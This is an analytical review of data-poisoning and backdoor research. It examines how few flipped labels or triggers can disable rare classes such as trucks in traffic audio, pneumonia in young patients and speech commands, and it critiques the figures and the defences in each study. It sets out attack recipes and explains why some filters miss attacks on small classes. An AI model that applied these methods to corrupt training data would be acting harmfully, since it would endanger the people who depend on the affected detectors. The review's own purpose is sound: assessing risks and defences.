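An ideal, locally dependent learner would not change its answer in the first row and would get the whole group wrong in the last row. The network changed more gradually. A model that copies the label of the most similar training image would be wrong on about 33%, 50% and 67% of the group, and the network's average errors are closer to those figures. Even with two wrong labels for every correct one, no group in any experiment fell to zero accuracy.

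The 74 points in the second row are the 126-image result mentioned earlier. This figure appears as an error rate in the paper's introduction, but in the results table it is the rise in error. The 126 images were equal in number to about 0.5% of the 25,000 clean training images, the same rate as in the truck example. For the five worst groups, error outside the attacked group rose by an average of 1.3 points.

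All these figures are for the worst-affected groups, which the researchers could identify only after running the attacks. An attacker who chose a group in advance might do worse, as might one who didn't know the victim's type of network. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the groups with a different network from the one they attacked, the rise in error in the worst group dropped from 74 points to 16. The attack also works less well on groups that are simple to describe. On a dataset of faces, adding two wrong records per correct one raised the error by 56 points in the worst cluster, but by 40 points in the worst group defined by age and race.

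The theorem covers only defences that work without human help. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied, carefully labelled validation set could reveal an attack, provided the developers know which groups to include.

### Larger models and the smallest groups

A network's size may affect whether it treats a group separately from the rest of the data. A small network has to draw a fairly simple boundary between classes, so correctly labelled examples just outside the group can hold the boundary in place. A large network can bend the boundary around the group.

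Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, tested this idea with 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. Their attacks were heavy, flipping 50%, 67% or, for the photographs only, 80% of the labels in a group defined by annotations such as age or religion.

With 67% of the labels flipped, the largest models lost more accuracy on the attacked groups than the smallest did, by 89% on the census records, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. With 50% flipped, the gap was similar on the census records but disappeared on the photographs. The gap was greatest for medium-sized groups. The training set contained 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. On comments of this kind, the very small language model BERT Tiny lost 2 points of accuracy and the larger BERT Medium lost 82.

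Developers should therefore be careful about testing a small model for vulnerability and then deploying a larger one. But the experiments provide little evidence about attacks that, like the one in the truck example, flip fewer than half of a group's labels.

Gupta and colleagues also extend the theorem to label flips, but the attack size they state is misleadingly large. In their Theorem 1, an attacker can make a locally dependent learner misclassify a group with share γ by flipping 2γn labels, although such a group usually holds only about γn records. For the trucks, that would mean 400 flips in a class of 200. The proof requires flipping only just over half of the group, or 101 trucks. The stated size is larger because, as a safety margin, the proof allows for a group four times its expected size and then takes half of that.

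Gupta and colleagues found that the smallest groups were the hardest to poison, with an average loss of only 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photographs. This seems to contradict the idea that rarity makes a class vulnerable. They conclude that attacks on small groups defined by annotations appear infeasible, because the model does not extend the false label to the whole group.

This finding may not apply to a rare class. The model in the comments experiment classified comments as toxic or not. A toxic comment about Hindus shares most of its insults with thousands of other toxic comments whose labels the attacker left alone, so the model can still learn the right answer from them. The 8,000 car clips can't help a model recognize trucks in the same way, because every correct "truck" label is inside the class under attack. The finding is more relevant to children in the nuScenes detection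 task, who share the label "pedestrian" with far more adults.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The calculations so far assume a particular kind of learner. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit that applies to any learner. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean records to classify a given input reliably, any defence can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned records in a training set of N.

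Intuitively, if more than one record in n is poisoned, a random draw of n records will on average contain at least one poisoned record, so the learner can no longer count on n clean records. A simple defence comes close to this limit by dividing the N records into N/n parts, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote. An added or removed record affects only one model, so the attacker has to corrupt roughly half of the N/n models to change the result.

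Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one in which each class forms a round cloud of points around its own centre. All the classes in that task are equally common, so applying the conjecture to a rare class takes an extra assumption. Suppose a learner needs m examples of trucks to recognise one. If trucks have a class share of β, it has to draw about m/β records to get them. Putting n = m/β into the conjecture gives

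tolerable poison ≈ N/n = Nβ/m

where Nβ is simply the number of truck clips. With 200 truck clips and a learner that needs ten of them, the limit is of the order of 20 records. "Of the order of" hides an unknown constant, so 20 could easily be off by several times. The formula is more useful for comparisons. A class with half the share tolerates half the poison, and so does a class that takes twice as many examples to learn.

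The formula also suggests that collecting more car clips will not protect the trucks. If the team added 990,000 car clips, N would grow a hundredfold, β would shrink by the same factor, and the limit would stay at about 20. This partly fits the claim by Abtahi and colleagues that only the number of poisoned samples matters, but the size of the data set can still make a difference, because the limit rises if the team collects more truck clips.

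In the conjecture, an attacker's additions and removals count separately, so one flipped label counts as two changes. The conjecture applies to one input at a time, so some trucks can be easier to attack than others, as in the first table.

### Does imbalance help or hinder the attacker?

Several experiments have tested how class rarity affects poisoning, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Much of the disagreement arises because the attacks targeted different classes.

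Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, report that imbalance makes backdoors more effective. They discarded images from nine of the ten classes in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until the tenth was up to 200 times the size of the others. They stamped a trigger on a fixed number of images from the nine small classes and relabelled them as the large class. The attack success rate rose steadily with the imbalance ratio and, in one setting, exceeded 95% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Detection methods also worked less well as imbalance grew.

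This experiment could exaggerate the effect for two reasons. First, discarding images made the training set smaller, so the same number of poisoned images became a larger share of it. Lin and colleagues say, however, that imbalanced sets were still more vulnerable at a fixed poisoning rate. Second, a model trained on few examples of a digit will misclassify some images of that digit as the large class even without a trigger, and these errors may count as successful attacks.

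Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, argue that imbalance makes backdoors harder to plant. Lin and colleagues cite this paper as showing that rare classes are especially susceptible to poisoning, which is close to the opposite of its main argument. In the paper, the attacker controls the whole training process and poisons images picked at random from all classes, so few of the poisoned images come from rare ones. Pang and colleagues expect this to make it hard to teach the model to respond to the trigger in images of rare classes. They add that developers often help rare classes by distorting their training images, for example by rotating them, and that strong distortions can obscure a trigger.

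The table shows how often each of four existing attacks succeeded when the class the attacker wanted the model to predict was common and when it was rare. The tests used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was 50 times the size of the smallest.

| Attack | Changes labels? | Success, common class as the answer | Success, rare class as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | no | 87% | 34% |
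| Sinusoidal signal | no | 91% | 41% |
| Input-aware | yes | 93% | 94% |
| WaNet | yes | 95% | 97% |

Rarity hindered only the two clean-label attacks, and only when the attacker wanted the model to predict a rare class. A clean-label attacker can poison only images that really belong to that class, and there are too few of them. An attacker who changes labels can also use images from other classes.

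For the trucks, the important direction of attack is the one that makes a model mistake a rare class for a common one. When Pang and colleagues tested four attacks in this direction, all four succeeded on 89% to 96% of images from the rarest classes, and three succeeded more often on those images than on images from the most common classes. These figures fit the results of Lin and colleagues better than they fit the idea that imbalance protects rare classes. Pang and colleagues used a training method that adjusts the image distortions in each class to help the rare ones, so this form of rebalancing did not stop the backdoors.

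Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found no strong link between a group's size and how hard it is to attack. They measured difficulty as the number of records an attacker has to add to make a model misclassify half of the group, relative to the size of the clean training set. They tested 12,317 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in census records.

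The calculations above, which imply that larger groups need more poison, do not apply here because Rose and colleagues used only linear models, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. Such a model cannot change its answer for one group without moving the boundary for everyone else. The best predictor of an attack's difficulty was how much worse a model must perform on the clean data to misclassify the group. Among women in clerical jobs, for instance, the attacker had to add records equal to 7% of the training set to attack those listed as "not in family", but only 2% for those listed as "unmarried".

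Their results do agree with the calculations on the effect of class overlap. Nearly all groups were easy to attack when the two classes overlapped, while attacks usually needed more poison when the classes were well separated. Overlap lowers the odds L, which lowers the share of labels an attacker has to flip.

| Work | What the attacker wants misclassified | Wanted answer | Effect of rarity or small size |
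|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | rare-class images with a trigger | the common class | attack succeeds more often |
| Pang and colleagues | images of any class with a trigger | a common or a rare class | clean-label attacks fail more often if the answer is a rare class |
| Rose and colleagues | one group within a class, no trigger | the other class | no strong link |
| Gupta and colleagues | one group within a class, no trigger | the other class | smallest groups hardest to attack |

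None of these experiments tests the attack on the trucks, in which the attacker flips the labels of a whole rare class without a trigger. Lin and colleagues come closest, because they move records from rare classes to a common one, but they measure success only on images that carry the trigger. The attacks in the two studies without triggers target groups within a larger class, where other records with the same label can limit the damage.

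## Experiments on acoustic, radar, radio and motion sensors

Dahme tested the attack on the trucks using real traffic sounds. His result is the most direct evidence that a few flips can disable a rare class in sensor data. However, it comes from a single-author preprint by the technology chief of the venture capital firm Hack VC, and some of its numbers are inconsistent with each other.

### Flipping truck labels in traffic sound

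He used a small convolutional network, a neural network that detects local patterns in images. It took MELAUDIS spectrograms as input and scored each clip for six classes: car, tram, truck, bus, motorcycle and bicycle. He trained it for 20 passes through the data and repeated each attack with three random seeds, because randomness in training can change the result. He counted how many unaltered test clips of trucks the network classified as cars.

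| Labels flipped | Share of the ≈182 training trucks | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | ≈0% |
| 48 | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100%) |
| 96 | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100%) |
| 192 | 105% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4%) |

On these figures, 48 flips were enough to make the network classify nearly every truck as a car, and overall accuracy did not move.

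In a second experiment he relabelled the same number of trucks and also stamped the bright square on their spectrograms. The network then classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, with or without the square. He concludes that a backdoor in a small class is no more than a label flip. But relabelling alone had left only about 5% of trucks correctly classified, so adding the square could hardly have changed the result. A fairer test would alter fewer trucks, so that the network still recognised most trucks without the square.

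### Checking the figures

The percentages fit a test set of 39 trucks, which is 15% of the 260 in the collection. If the three networks trained on 48 flips classified 38, 38 and 36 of these trucks as cars, that would give exactly the reported average and interval. The interval covers only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from testing on so few trucks. A result of 37 out of 39 is compatible with a true misclassification rate from about 83% to 99%, and even 83% would be a severe failure.

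The last row of the table cannot be right as described, because it reports 192 flipped labels in a class of 182. Dahme calculated the number of flips from the whole collection but flipped labels only among the training trucks. If his program flipped the label of every training truck, that network was trained without any "truck" labels. Yet it misclassified trucks as cars at the same rate as the network that kept three quarters of its truck labels. Perhaps 48 flips were enough to do all the damage, but the results would look the same if the network had classified most trucks as cars before the attack.

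The first row is supposed to rule this out. It gives the share of trucks that the clean network classified as cars as "≈0%", without an interval, and the preprint does not report the clean network's recall on trucks. That recall matters because the reported overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If the clean network recognised nearly all the trucks, losing them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. He writes that a loss of this size is smaller than the variation between training runs, but he does not report how much accuracy varied.

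There are several ways to explain the missing 2.6 points:

- The clean network may have mistaken about 37 cars for trucks, and the poisoned one may have stopped doing so. The gains would then cancel the losses, but about half of the clean network's truck detections would have been false.
- The clean network may have classified most trucks as buses or trams. The attack would then have replaced one wrong answer with another.
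- The "≈0%" may be wrong, and the clean network may already have classified most trucks as cars.

The clean network's overall accuracy is low enough that the last two explanations remain possible, but it does not show which explanation is correct. A model that labelled every clip "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points less, which is a difference of 46 clips in a test set of about 1,440. If the clean network classified every car correctly, it recognised only 46 of the roughly 225 other vehicles, and 37 of those 46 would have to be trucks. If it recognised more of the other vehicles, it must have misclassified some cars.

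A machine-generated summary of Parineh's data paper lists 7,345 recordings of vehicle sounds and 2,955 of idling vehicles. Dahme reports about 9,600 clips of single vehicles, so he probably included idling vehicles or cut some recordings into several clips. If he cut up recordings, pieces of the same one could have ended up in both the training set and the test set. He does not describe how he split the data.

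A *confusion matrix* for the clean network, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class, would answer most of these questions. Producing one should not take long, since the recordings are public and the preprint refers to a companion repository with the full code. Until then, the 95.7% figure is better treated as a striking preliminary result than as a measurement of the effect of 48 flips.

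### How far the result carries

The preprint extends its conclusions to thermal cameras, radio monitoring, radar and lidar, but contains no experiments on any of them. Part of the argument applies to any sensor, because failing to recognize a class that makes up 3% of the data lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points. But the number of flipped labels needed to cause that failure depends on how much the classes overlap and on how the network learns. A radar network that separates cyclists cleanly from background echoes might tolerate far more wrong labels than a sound network that often confuses trucks with cars. Dahme acknowledges that he tested only one small network, and that the small number of trucks partly explains his result.

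Results could differ even on another set of traffic recordings. *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring* (2023) lists 3,903 cars, 511 trucks, 251 motorcycles and 53 buses in IDMT-TRAFFIC, the German benchmark. Trucks make up almost 11% of these events, four times their share in Melbourne. A poisoning rate of 0.5% would cover less than 5% of the trucks, and altering a quarter of them would require a rate of about 2.7%. The buses would be much easier to attack, because 0.5% of the data equals about 45% of that class.

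### Hand gestures measured by radar

Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, tested label flips on data from a millimetre-wave radar, which tracks a person's movements with very short radio waves. Twenty-five volunteers pushed, pulled, slid a hand left or right, and turned it clockwise or anticlockwise. The data were balanced, with 1,775 recordings of each gesture. The team trained on 6,300 recordings from four rooms and tested on 2,250 from another.

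They compared two ways of training the same network. Ordinary training reached 96.4% accuracy on clean data. *Contrastive learning*, which first teaches the network to represent recordings with the same label similarly and recordings with different labels differently, reached 97.9%. They then tried three attacks:

- A *random* attack changes a gesture's label to any other gesture.
- An *inner-trajectory* attack changes it to a gesture along the same path, such as "push" to "pull".
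- An *across-trajectory* attack changes it to a gesture along a different path, such as "push" to "slide left".

When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels at random, the accuracy of both networks fell to around 70%, a larger drop than the simple models of learning predict. An ideal classifier would have lost almost nothing on well-separated gestures, because the true label would still have been by far the most common label for each gesture. A model that copied the label of the most similar training recording would have been right about 80% of the time. The result makes it more plausible that 26% wrong labels could seriously damage a trained network's performance on a class, although a random attack on six equal classes is quite different from flipping one rare class to a common one.

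Contrastive learning lost accuracy faster than ordinary training, because false labels also corrupt the comparisons it learns from. Singha and colleagues found that the random attack lowered the contrastive network's overall accuracy the most, followed by the inner-trajectory attack. But the two trajectory attacks change only a few chosen classes, so overall accuracy understates their effect on those classes. If an attack made the network miss every push and nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by at most about a sixth. The ranking therefore doesn't show which attack is best at making the network miss a single gesture.

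They also tested a defence in which the network first learns to represent the recordings without using any labels. It then compares each recording's label with the most common label among its 250 nearest neighbours, and gives most weight in training to recordings where the two agree. Under all three attacks, accuracy with this defence stayed almost level with up to 20% of labels flipped, and was above 90% with 40% flipped. Under the random attack, it was still above 90% with 80% flipped.

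The last figure is less surprising if the attacker spreads the false labels evenly. When 80% of a gesture's labels are divided equally among the five other gestures, each false label gets 16% and the true one keeps 20%, so the true label is still the most common. An attacker who always uses the same false label has to change only slightly more than half of the labels.

The defence would need changes to work well on the Melbourne trucks because the class is small. There are about 182 training trucks, so even if the network placed them all next to each other, the 250 nearest neighbours of each truck would include about 70 other vehicles. If those were all cars, flipping 31% of the truck labels to "car" would be enough to make "car" the majority label. A class with fewer than about 125 recordings would be outvoted even without an attack, and the defence would tend to discard its correct labels.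 Using fewer neighbours would help, but the developers would have to choose a number that suits the smallest class.

### Radio signals altered before anyone records them

A modulation classifier identifies how a transmitter has encoded data in a radio wave so that a receiver can decode the data. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) simulates an attack on a classifier for 11 encoding schemes. The attacker alters some signals before transmission so that the transmitter's amplifier distorts them, and this distortion becomes the trigger. As with tampering at a microphone, checks on the stored file would not expose the change.

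The simulated data set had 10,000 symbols, or short blocks of signal. When the attacker altered 5% of them, the classifier labeled about 95% of the test signals containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen scheme. Two earlier attacks, which altered the stored data instead, needed poisoning rates of 12% and 15% to reach the same success rate. The new attack's success rate stayed above 92% across a wide range of noise levels, and the poisoned classifier's accuracy on clean signals remained within about 2% of the clean model's. Three standard detection methods failed to find the backdoor.

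Salmi and Bogucka present physical poisoning as a way around the security that protects stored data, but their attacker also has to get false labels for the altered symbols into the data set. This would be easiest for an attacker who operates the transmitter and tells the developers which scheme it is using. The amplifier, the radio channel and the noise are simulated, so the experiment does not show whether the trigger would still work with real equipment.

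It also has little bearing on rare classes. The paper doesn't give the number of symbols or the results for each scheme. If the schemes were equally common and the attacker drew from the ten non-target schemes, the 500 altered symbols would make up about 5.5% of each. A drone signal that appears in less than 1% of a monitoring system's recordings, one of the cases Dahme has in mind, would be a very different target.

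### Spoken commands

Two studies of speech recognition report what share of a class the attacker altered. Both attacks used an everyday sound as the trigger.

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used Google's Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings whose classes differ greatly in size. Of the 85,511 training recordings, 53,534 are of miscellaneous words, while each of the ten commands has about 3,000. The smallest class, silence and background noise, has 668.

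In the main attack, they added a quiet clap to 10% of the miscellaneous words and relabelled them as "left". The network then classified 99.75% of test words with the clap as "left". The altered recordings made up about 6% of the training set and outnumbered the real recordings of "left". In a follow-up, the team kept only a fixed number of altered recordings and found that a few dozen were enough for the attack to succeed often.

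The attack also worked on a much smaller class. When the team altered 10% of the recordings of "no", or about 313 of 3,130, the success rate was 99.5%. The class makes up 3.7% of all recordings, not far above the share of the trucks, and the altered recordings made up only 0.4%. However, the team tested the attacked class only with the clap present, so the experiment does not show whether the network still recognised "no" without it.

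The next table shows how well several filters removed the poison in the main attack. The last filter groups recordings by representations learned without labels, then discards any recording whose label is in the minority within its group.

| Filter | Altered recordings removed | Clean recordings removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 24% | 99.3% |
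| Spectral signatures | 70% | 43% | 99.5% |
| Grouping without labels | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |

Spectral signatures removed most of the poisoned recordings but did not weaken the attack, because about 1,600 remained and a few dozen are enough. Grouping the recordings without using their labels worked much better, except when the trigger was a loud clap and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

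To keep more of the clean data, Thebaud and colleagues also tried removing recordings from only the class with the largest share of suspicious recordings. This worked in most of their tests but failed for one of the attacks on "no", where so little data was poisoned that the filter picked the wrong class and left every altered recording in place. The attack's success rate in that test was 97.5%. A defence that looks for the most suspicious class can therefore miss an attack on a small class.

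*Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems* (Li, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs to make a voice assistant classify "activate" as "deactivate". The study used 30,043 recorded commands and compared poisoning with false labels to clean-label poisoning. For the clean-label attack, the researchers chose recordings either at random or by how easily a similar network confused them with the other command. The shares in the table refer only to the class from which the attacker drew recordings.

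| Share of the class altered | Success with false labels | Success with true labels, random recordings | Success with true labels, ambiguous recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 2% | 81% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 95% | 21% | 80% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97% | 99.8% |

An attacker who picked ambiguous recordings needed far fewer of them, which fits the idea that examples near the boundary between two classes are the easiest to exploit. Dahme's experiment, which used a random sample of trucks, may therefore understate what a careful attacker could do.

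The results varied widely between training runs. In one run, altering 1.5% of the class gave a success rate of 99.3%. Li and colleagues quote this result in their abstract, but describe the 1.5% as a share of the training data. When they repeated the attack with ten different seeds, the success rate averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. With 10% of the class altered, the average was 93.5% and the standard deviation only 4.4 points. A single run can therefore be badly misleading when there are few altered records, as there are for a rare class.

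They do not give the sizes of the two attacked classes, so the shares cannot be converted into numbers of recordings.

### Wearable motion sensors

In work on wearable sensors, "backdoor" sometimes refers to attacks other than poisoning. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) attack classifiers that recognise activities or identify people by their walk. Their attacker cannot change the training data. Instead, a separate program learns from the classifier's outputs how to alter each new reading so that the classifier gets it wrong. This is evasion, because the classifier stays the same, and the results don't show how many training records an attacker would have to change to poison it.

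The experiments by Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih used poisoned training data from wearable sensors, but included no rare, dangerous activity. Singha and colleagues also cite two earlier papers on label flipping in wearable activity recognition, whose defences assume that developers already have some trusted data. For a fall detector, that data would have to include verified falls, which are the hardest recordings to collect.

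### How few experiments tested a rare class

Dahme's experiment is the only one in the table that measures whether a network still recognises ordinary members of a rare class after an attack. None of the table's experiments used automotive radar, lidar or sonar.

| Work | Signal | Class the attacker altered | Within-class poisoned share | Balanced data? | Rare class tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
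| Dahme | traffic sound | trucks, ≈182 in training (2.7% of all clips) | 26% and above | no (ρ ≈ 37) | yes, but without clean recall |
| Singha and colleagues | radar, hand gestures | one or more of six gestures, ≈1,050 each in training | about 20% in the random attack that cut accuracy to 70% | yes | no |
| Salmi and Bogucka | radio, simulated | encoding schemes, sizes not given | about 5.5% if balanced | not stated | no |
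| Thebaud and colleagues | speech | miscellaneous words, 53,534 (63%) | 10% | no (ρ ≈ 80) | no |
| Thebaud and colleagues | speech | "no", 3,130 (3.7%) | 10% | no (ρ ≈ 80) | small class, only with the trigger |
| Li and colleagues | speech | "activate" or "deactivate", sizes not given | 1–50% | not stated | no |

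## Experiments on medical images and signals

Medical researchers have measured the effects of false labels on small groups of patients more carefully than sensor researchers have measured their effects on rare classes. Most of the medical experiments study a subpopulation within a common diagnosis rather than a rare diagnosis. An X-ray model that misses pneumonia in children is similar to a driving model that misses children among pedestrians.

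### Flipping pneumonia labels for one group of patients

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attacked a network that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 26,684 images from a public competition and repeated each experiment five times with different splits, training on about 18,500 images and testing on about 5,500. They defined 17 patient groups: two by sex, five by age and ten by sex and age together.

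In each experiment, the researchers chose one group and relabelled 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its pneumonia images as "no finding" in the training and validation sets. They did not change the test labels. The paper does not report how many images in each group show pneumonia, so these percentages cannot be converted into poisoning rates.

The main outcome was the *false-negative rate*, the share of pneumonia patients whom the network classifies as healthy. Among patients under 20, this rate was significantly higher with 75% flipped than with none, while the network's overall performance did not change significantly. But with only five training runs per setting, a statistical test can easily miss a modest change.

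The paper shows most false-negative rates only in charts, but it gives figures comparing young patients with the average. With half of their pneumonia labels flipped, young patients had a false-negative rate 4 points below the rate for all patients. With three quarters flipped, it was 5 points above. The clean network was therefore probably better than average at finding pneumonia in the young, and the attack had to cancel that advantage before their rate could rise above the average. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an attacker could stop near the point where the two rates are equal, so that a comparison between groups would show nothing unusual.

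The attack also affected results on two outside datasets, CheXpert (191,023 images after filtering) and MIMIC (230,711). The researchers measured this with a vulnerability score, ν, which is positive when a group falls behind the average as the attacker flips more labels. For women, ν was 3.91 on the original test set, 3.18 on CheXpert and 3.12 on MIMIC. For patients aged 60 to 80, it was 2.54, 2.45 and 2.41.

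The attacks transferred less consistently on another measure, the share of patients classified as healthy who actually have pneumonia. For the 60 to 80 group, the score on this measure was 2.06 on the original data but negative on both outside collections. The attack on patients under 20 did not transfer, which Kulkarni and colleagues attribute to a lack of children in the outside data. A hospital that tests a purchased model only on adults could miss the same fault.

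### What the vulnerability score measures

To calculate ν, Kulkarni and colleagues compare the group's false-negative rate with the overall rate at each flipping rate r. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α − νr))

α sets the curve's position and ν sets its steepness. The paper describes y as the difference between the two false-negative rates, but this curve can't produce the negative values that a difference could take. y seems more likely to record only whether the group did worse than average.

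The results for men and women support this reading. When the attacker targeted women, ν was 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men. When the attacker targeted men, ν was 3.59 for men and −3.59 for women. The two sexes' distances from the average would normally differ because they contribute different numbers of images, but whenever one sex does worse than average, the other does better, which would produce scores of equal size and opposite sign.

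If so, ν measures how reliably a group moves from better than average to worse than average, not how many patients the network misses. Suppose the curve for patients under 20 reaches its midpoint when 60% of labels are flipped. With a ν of 3.85, the probability that the group does worse than average would rise from 9% with no labels flipped to 82% with all of them flipped.

| Age | Training images | ν, main network (DenseNet121) | ν, ResNet50 | ν, InceptionV3 |
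|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1,071 | 3.85 | 3.07 | 3.37 |
| 20–40 | 4,682 | 3.11 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| 40–60 | 8,149 | 0.94 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| 60–80 | 4,380 | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.65 |
| Over 80 | 224 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

Kulkarni and colleagues exclude the over-80s from their conclusions because the test set had only about 50 images of them. Among the other age groups, the smallest was the most vulnerable and the largest the least vulnerable on all three networks. But men and women, who each make up about half of the data, were about as vulnerable as patients under 20. Which sex was more vulnerable depended on the network.

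Dividing the young patients by sex weakens the link with rarity further. Male patients under 20, with 638 training images, had a ν of 3.16, the highest of the combined groups. Female patients under 20, with 433, had the lowest, −0.18. Flipping the female patients' labels still harmed the male patients, whose score in that experiment was 1.99. The network may have applied the false labels to young patients in general. The female patients' score may also be unreliable, because the test set had only 137 images of them.

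In an appendix, the researchers compare ν with two other measures they considered. Both correlated strongly and negatively with group size (−0.87 and −0.89 for false negatives), meaning that smaller groups appeared more vulnerable. For ν, the correlation was 0.34 and not statistically significant. They chose ν because the alternatives missed some groups that an attack harmed.

The rejected measures do not settle the question either, because they give larger values for smaller groups even when the harm is the same. Suppose an attack raises one group's false-negative rate by 20 points and affects nobody else. If the group accounts for 6% of pneumonia cases, the average rises by 1.2 points, so the gap between group and average widens by 18.8 points. If the group accounts for 56% of cases, the gap widens by only 8.8 points. Comparing each group's recall with its own recall before the attack would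 avoid this problem.

### Can the network recognise the group?

The group's size may matter less when the network cannot identify its members. Jones and Glocker (2025) explain in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that a network that can recognise a group can learn separate rules for it, including rules based on false labels. Otherwise, it has to use one rule for everyone.

Suppose 80% of the images with a certain appearance show disease, whichever group the patient belongs to, and an attacker flips a quarter of the positive labels in one group. If an ideal network can recognise the group, the probability of disease it learns for these images falls to 60% for that group and stays at 80% for everyone else. If it cannot, the probability falls for all patients, to 70% if the group makes up half of the data but only to 78.8% if it makes up 6%. Everyone else's correct labels therefore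 protect a small group well when the network cannot recognise it. This probably happened with the smallest groups in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

Jones and Glocker tested the idea on 11 combinations of medical data set and patient characteristic, using skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They mislabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative and compared ten models trained on these labels with ten trained on the original ones. They also scored how well a network could identify the group, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect identification. Where this score was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Above 0.9, groups that were easier to identify tended to lose more accuracy when targeted. In the chest X-ray collections, networks identified a patient's sex with scores of at least 0.98, which fits the high vulnerability of both sexes in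 the pneumonia experiment.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, also varied the group's size. Their network classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. They grouped images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. They relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of two "dense" categories as "not dense". They were simulating honest mistakes, but an attacker could make the same changes.

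The table shows recall for dense tissue in the mislabelled group. The researchers set the decision threshold to produce 10% false alarms on a validation set, which had either correct labels or the same kind of false labels as the training set.

| Group with false labels | Share of images | Recall before | Recall after, correct validation labels | Recall after, false validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
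| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third of images | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

Fujifilm's share of the images matches the trucks' share of the Melbourne clips. The false labels covered about 400 Fujifilm training images, about 0.35% of the training set. Recall fell by 17 points for Fujifilm images and hardly changed for the other two manufacturers. This is good evidence that a few false labels can harm a small, recognisable group, but the effect was smaller than in Dahme, which reported a nearly complete failure after flipping 26% of the truck labels.

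The false-alarm rate on Fujifilm images fell from 6.9% to 1.3%, which means the network had become less likely to classify any of them as dense. A lower threshold for Fujifilm images would probably recover some of the missed cases.

The Hologic result has a different cause. When most of the validation set contains the same false labels, a correct detection of dense tissue is often counted as a false alarm. The developers then raise the threshold to remove these apparent errors, and the network misses nearly half of the dense cases. With correct validation labels, the same training errors did little harm. Rarity made a group more vulnerable in this experiment only when the validation labels were correct.

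A network that cannot recognise patient groups might resist such attacks. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) removed most information about age and sex from numerical summaries of lung scans before training a cancer predictor on them. They then flipped the cancer labels of one sex. The difference in recall between men and women rose to nearly 1 with the original summaries but never exceeded 0.046 with the altered ones.

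A small difference does not show that the predictor still finds cancer, because a model that misses every case has zero recall for both sexes. The paper does not report recall for either sex or whether the attack flipped only positive labels. If it also flipped negative labels, it would have labelled many healthy patients as having cancer, and part of the difference could come from false alarms.

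### Backdoors in heart recordings

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a backdoor experiment on electrocardiograms as part of *SoK*, their review of security research on medical AI. They used a public set of 8,528 recordings, each at least nine seconds long, in four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), other rhythms and noise. They added a short cosine wave to some training recordings and relabelled them as atrial fibrillation. They attacked a 13-layer network that had won a competition on the same data.

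The attack success rate was 97.67% when the wave lasted 2% of the recording and the poisoning rate was 5%. Accuracy on clean recordings fell only from 85% to 83%. With the same wave and a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack never succeeded. The success rate was nearly 100% when the wave lasted 5% of the recording and the poisoning rate was 10%.

The data set has 8,528 recordings, so a poisoning rate of 1% would alter at most 85 of them, and 5% would alter at most 426. These numbers are compatible with the claim by Abtahi and colleagues that 100 to 500 samples are enough. Because the experiment used only one size of data set, they are equally compatible with the attack needing a minimum share of the training data rather than a certain number of samples.

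The amount of poisoned data an attack needs also depends on the model and the trigger. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues attacked models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die. The trigger was a set of small changes to measurements such as blood pressure. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack on logistic regression, a simple statistical model, succeeded 94% of the time.

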